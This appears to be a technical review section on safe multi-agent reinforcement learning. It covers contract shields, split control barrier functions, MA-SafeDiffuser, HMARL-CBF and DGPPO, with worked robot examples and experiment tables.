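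Masks can be less strict than that. According to Adalat and colleagues, a 2022 method by Melcer and colleagues starts from one safe joint action in each state and adds actions to the masks as long as every combination remains safe. At the doorway, it could start with both robots waiting and then allow one to go. But if it happens to allow A to go first, it can't add the same action for B, and the team earns 1 instead of 3.

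### What a contract adds

A contract gives each agent an obligation, written in temporal logic, and the other agents' masks can be set on the assumption that the agent will meet it. If A must wait until B has passed, B's mask can allow B to go. The team can now earn 3, though A can no longer go first. The permitted joint actions are still a product of separate masks, but the contract determines what those masks are.

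The obligations may depend on one another in a circle, with A's mask safe only because of B's obligation and B's only because of A's. An earlier method by Brorholt and colleagues excludes this by putting the agents in a fixed order and letting each rely only on those before it. Adalat and colleagues instead check the whole contract at once:

1. List every combination of an environment state and a record of progress on each obligation, leaving out those in which an agent has already broken its obligation.
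2. For each entry, look for a non-empty mask for every agent such that all combinations of permitted actions lead only to entries still on the list.
3. Delete the entries for which no such masks exist, and repeat until nothing changes.
4. Accept the contract if the starting state is still on the list and the obligations together imply the team's safety rule.

The result resembles a controlled invariant set, except that each agent must be able to work out its current mask from its own observations and the name of the contract in force, and then act on that mask. The circular reasoning is sound because the team starts on the list and every permitted joint action keeps it there. The agents don't need to trust one another because the masks block any action that would break an obligation.

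The safety rule can be a list of requirements, one for each agent, so the method covers per-agent limits that must hold at every step, but not limits on average cost.

### Choosing between contracts

A program checks many candidate contracts before training and keeps those that pass. During training, the agents use one contract for a block of episodes, record the average return, and then try another. Once they have tried them all, they choose the contract with the highest

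$$\hat\mu_C+\beta\sqrt{\frac{\ln(1+\max\{1,\sum_{C'}N_{C'}\})}{N_C}},$$

where $\hat\mu_C$ is the average return under contract $C$ and $N_C$ is the number of blocks in which the agents used it. Both give less weight to older blocks, because the agents' policies keep improving. The second term favours contracts with little recent data. Agents switch only between episodes, so they never combine masks from two contracts.

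Adalat and colleagues prove that if some accepted contract permits the best safe policy, the best return available under the accepted contracts equals the best safe return. Such a contract can exist in principle when the team sees the full state and has no limits on average cost, because the team then has a best policy that is deterministic and so fits separate masks. But the candidate contracts may not include that one, and the theorem doesn't guarantee that the agents will select it or learn the best policy under it.

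### The contract experiments

The tests used six simulated tasks, with three runs of a million steps for each of 15 algorithm variants. The last column shows whether ordinary local masks, without contracts, could enforce the rule.

| Task | Safety rule | Contracts checked | Accepted | Ordinary masks possible? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car Platoon | Every car keeps a safe gap | 12,001 | 22 | Yes |
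| Flatland (trains) | No train becomes deadlocked | 4,097 | 337 | Yes |
| Level-Based Foraging | No agent fails to load food | 4,097 | 390 | Yes |
| Connector | Every reserved route stays clear | 4,097 | 81 | No |
| RWARE (warehouse) | No robot blocks a requested delivery | 1,369 | 16 | No |
| Pressure Plate | The runner can always get back | 2 | 1 | No |

In Pressure Plate, two agents hold doors open by standing on plates while a third runs through to a goal. An agent might step off its plate and trap the runner, so the runner can enter a doorway only if a contract obliges the others to stay on their plates until someone reaches the goal.

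Where ordinary masks existed, agents using contracts earned more reward than agents using those masks, and came close to the results of a shielded learner with central control. The paper shows this only as curves, so the size of the gain is hard to state. Training took about as long as with ordinary shields, not counting the time to find the contracts.

The tests are small, with two or three learning agents in the standard versions. Pressure Plate had only two candidate contracts, so it doesn't show that the search can discover useful obligations by itself. In the warehouse task, none of the accepted contracts was stricter than the safety rule, so the gain apparently came from choosing the masks together.

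### Barrier functions and who must give way

Robots that move continuously have infinitely many states, so a program can't list them. A control barrier function $b$ assigns each state a number that is at least zero when the state is safe. The agents must choose actions that satisfy

$$\dot b+\alpha(b)\ge0,$$

where $\dot b$ is the rate at which $b$ changes, and $\alpha$ is an increasing function with $\alpha(0)=0$. The agents may approach the limit, but ever more slowly, and at $b=0$ they can't go further.

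For example, suppose two robots on a track can change speed instantly and must stay at least 1 metre apart. Let $b$ be the gap minus 1 metre, and let $\alpha(b)=b$. At a gap of 3 metres, $b=2$, so their speeds towards each other may add up to at most 2 metres a second. This condition limits both robots' actions together, but each has to choose its own action without knowing the other's.

Ravish, Kushwaha and colleagues (2026), in *MA-SafeDiffuser*, split the condition between the agents. Write $\nabla_ib\cdot u_i$ for the effect of agent $i$'s movement on $b$. The agents then satisfy separately

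$$\nabla_1b\cdot u_1+\rho_1\alpha(b)\ge0\quad\text{and}\quad\nabla_2b\cdot u_2+\rho_2\alpha(b)\ge0,\qquad\rho_1+\rho_2=1.$$

Adding the two gives the original condition. With equal shares, each robot on the track may approach at up to 1 metre a second. With shares of 0.75 and 0.25, the limits are 1.5 and 0.5. These shares determine which robot has to slow down more, whereas the cost shares in *SafeDiSTL* determine which agent receives the penalty during training. Like the caps at the junction, the split limits rule out some safe combinations. With equal shares, for example, one robot can't approach at 2 metres a second while the other stands still. But the robots continuously recompute their limits as the gap between them changes.

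An agent may also misjudge where its neighbour is. Ravish and colleagues therefore require the left side of each agent's condition to be at least a margin $m$ instead of zero, where $m$ is proportional to the largest possible error. On the track, an error of up to 0.2 metres requires a margin of 0.1 metres a second for each robot.

### How symmetric rules produce deadlock

A safety filter usually replaces an agent's intended action with the nearest permitted one. Suppose the two robots meet head-on in a corridor and both try to drive forwards. Each slows down as the gap closes, and they nearly stop about a metre apart. Standing still is then the permitted action nearest to driving forwards, so neither backs away, and the robots stay safe but never reach their destinations.

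Ravish and colleagues propose giving the agents slightly unequal shares to break the symmetry. In this corridor, that would only change where they stop. The shares multiply $\alpha(b)$, which is zero at the minimum distance, so even the robot with the larger share can't move forward there. A constant offset would work better. If one robot must retreat at 0.2 metres a second and the other may advance at 0.2, the gap stays the same and the pair moves out of the corridor. Ravish and colleagues also suggest adding conditions that require progress towards intermediate points, and loosening the safety conditions early in planning.

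### MA-SafeDiffuser

MA-SafeDiffuser is a planner that starts with random paths and turns them into plausible ones over many small steps, correcting each step to satisfy the barrier conditions. A final filter checks each movement before the agents carry it out. The centralised version corrects all the agents together, while the decentralised version uses shares and messages between neighbours.

Ravish and colleagues tested it in a simulated maze of 36 rooms joined by narrow doors. The table gives the average number of violations over three runs, with and without the barrier conditions.

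| Agents | Central: with / without | Reduction | Decentralised: with / without | Reduction |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 9.0 / 23.7 | 62% | 16.0 / 22.7 | 29% |
| 4 | 11.3 / 42.7 | 73% | 45.0 / 73.7 | 39% |
| 8 | 40.0 / 87.3 | 54% | 70.7 / 88.7 | 20% |

The paper claims a reduction of 40–60% across all settings, but the decentralised version falls short of this every time. Most importantly for per-agent safety, the paper's counting rule covers getting too close to a wall, crossing one and leaving the maze, but doesn't mention collisions between agents. Although the planner enforces a minimum distance between them, these results don't show how well.

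In a comparison with four agents, every MA-SafeDiffuser agent reached its goal, while none did under MAPPO-Lagrangian, which averaged 532 violations. MAPPO-Lagrangian trained for only 600 episodes, so the comparison is weak evidence of what it could learn with more training.

### HMARL-CBF

*HMARL-CBF* (Ahmad, Sabouni and colleagues, 2025) combines barrier functions with reinforcement learning on two levels. In its driving tests, each car's upper-level policy picks a skill: cruising, speeding up, yielding, or changing lane left or right. A lower level then carries out the skill by solving a small optimisation problem at every step, with one barrier condition for each nearby car and others for the edges of the road. The agents learn some of the problem's settings, including how cautious the barrier conditions are.

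These tests avoid shares by defining the margin as the distance to the other car minus a required distance that grows with the car's own speed. The margin's rate of change depends on the car's own acceleration and both cars' current speeds, but not on the other car's acceleration. Each car can therefore check its conditions without predicting what its neighbours will do. But it alone must protect its margin, so if another car cuts in, it has to brake as hard as necessary.

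The next table gives the percentage of cars that reached their destinations. Crashing and leaving the road count as failures. The baselines use penalties in the reward instead of barrier conditions, and the "random skills" version keeps the lower level but picks skills at random.

| | Cars | HMARL-CBF | Random skills | Best baseline |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Merging | 15 | 99 | 94 | 48 |
| Intersection | 30 | 97 | 86 | 73 |
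| Roundabout | 30 | 99 | 68 | 85 |
| Bottleneck | 25 | 99 | 65 | 75 |
| Tollgate | 40 | 99 | 91 | 11 |

Raising the baselines' safety penalties five- or tenfold in the bottleneck didn't close the gap. The best result was 72%.

The filters can't replace a policy that learns when to yield. At the roundabout and the bottleneck, cars with barrier conditions and random skills did worse than the best baseline (see the random-skills column). The paper doesn't separate their failures by cause, so some may have got stuck instead of crashing.

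Ahmad and colleagues prove that the cars stay safe as long as they satisfy the barrier conditions, yet 1–3% of cars failed. One likely reason is that the conditions use a simplified model of a car, while the simulator uses a more detailed physics engine. The success rate counts individual cars but doesn't show whether cars on certain routes fail more often.

### Learning a barrier function without a model

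In *Discrete GCBF Proximal Policy Optimization for Multi-Agent Safe Optimal Control*, Zhang, So and colleagues (2025) consider agents that don't know the dynamics and see only within a certain radius. Their method, DGPPO, learns the barrier function and the policy together. It comes from the same researchers as Def-MARL and uses the same sign convention, in which positive values mean danger.

The barrier function is the previous section's safety value with its sign reversed and without the discount:

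$$B(x)=\max_{k\ge0}h(x_k).$$

After one step, the same future contains one moment fewer, so its worst value can't have risen. This is why any policy's worst future value meets the barrier condition in discrete time,

$$B(x')-B(x)+\alpha(B(x))\le0,$$

whenever $B(x)\le0$. The agents can therefore learn a barrier function from experience, by estimating how their current policy will turn out.

Each agent has a limited view, so it applies a shared function to its own observations, which can include any number of neighbours. As in Def-MARL, the team's value is the worst of the agents' values. The function also works for teams of other sizes.

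DGPPO trains the agents to do the task better in states where the policy meets the barrier condition and to reduce the violation in states where it doesn't, so it uses no filter. Zhang and colleagues set negative values of the condition's left side to zero before averaging, because otherwise values from safe states would offset violations in dangerous ones. For example, if the left side is $-3$ in one state and $+1$ in another, the plain average is $-1$, which looks safe. Replacing the $-3$ with zero gives an average of 0.5, which correctly shows a violation.

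The theory guarantees safety if the agents learn a valid barrier function and a policy that satisfies its condition. Training may not achieve either exactly, and no filter blocks a bad action afterwards. Zhang and colleagues tested DGPPO on tasks in three simulation engines, using the same settings throughout. They report safety rates near 100%, matching the most cautious baselines, and task performance matching baselines that ignored safety.

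Ahmad and colleagues included DGPPO in their own tests with simulated lidar and report comparatively high success and reward for HMARL-CBF. But HMARL-CBF's barrier conditions use the agents' equations of motion, which DGPPO does not have.

In *Safe Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Through Neural Graph Control Barrier Functions*, Deng, Li and colleagues (2026) train a network to imitate a filter, adding a learned correction to the actions of a fixed MAPPO policy. They claim zero violations, but the violation rate in their table is 3.3%, compared with 2.3% for MACPO, 8.4% for MAPPO-Lagrangian and 31.2% for MAPPO. The agents covered 83% of their targets, compared with 73% for MACPO. Deng and colleagues acknowledge that the corrections can cause deadlocks in narrow passages.

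### When the filters have no common solution

An agent with several neighbours has to satisfy a condition for each, and sometimes no action satisfies them all. Suppose robot B stands between A and C on the track, 1.1 metres from each. With equal shares and the margin of 0.1 metres a second for position errors, B must move away from both A and C at 0.05 metres a second or more. It can't do both, so the margin leaves B without a permitted action, even though all three robots would be safe if they stood still.

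The problem can also be physical, as in the leaky corners of the previous section. Dividing the responsibility differently helps only if some joint action is safe. The methods differ in how they deal with such conflicts, and in what they need to know about the dynamics:

| | Knowledge of the dynamics | If the conditions conflict |
|---|---|---|
| Contract shields | A finite model of every possible outcome, without probabilities | The search rejects the contract before training |
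| MA-SafeDiffuser | How each movement changes the agents' positions | The planner can relax the conditions, at the risk of a violation |
| HMARL-CBF | Equations of motion in which the action enters linearly | The safety theorem no longer applies |
| DGPPO | None, but it needs experience from a simulator | Training reduces the worst violation, without a guarantee |

Only contract shields rule out such conflicts before the agents act, and they need a model small enough to check completely. Ravish and colleagues assume in their proofs that the agents can meet the conditions, or that the planner can phase out any relaxation by the end of planning. They list dense crowds as a limitation, because an agent with many neighbours is more likely to have conflicting conditions.
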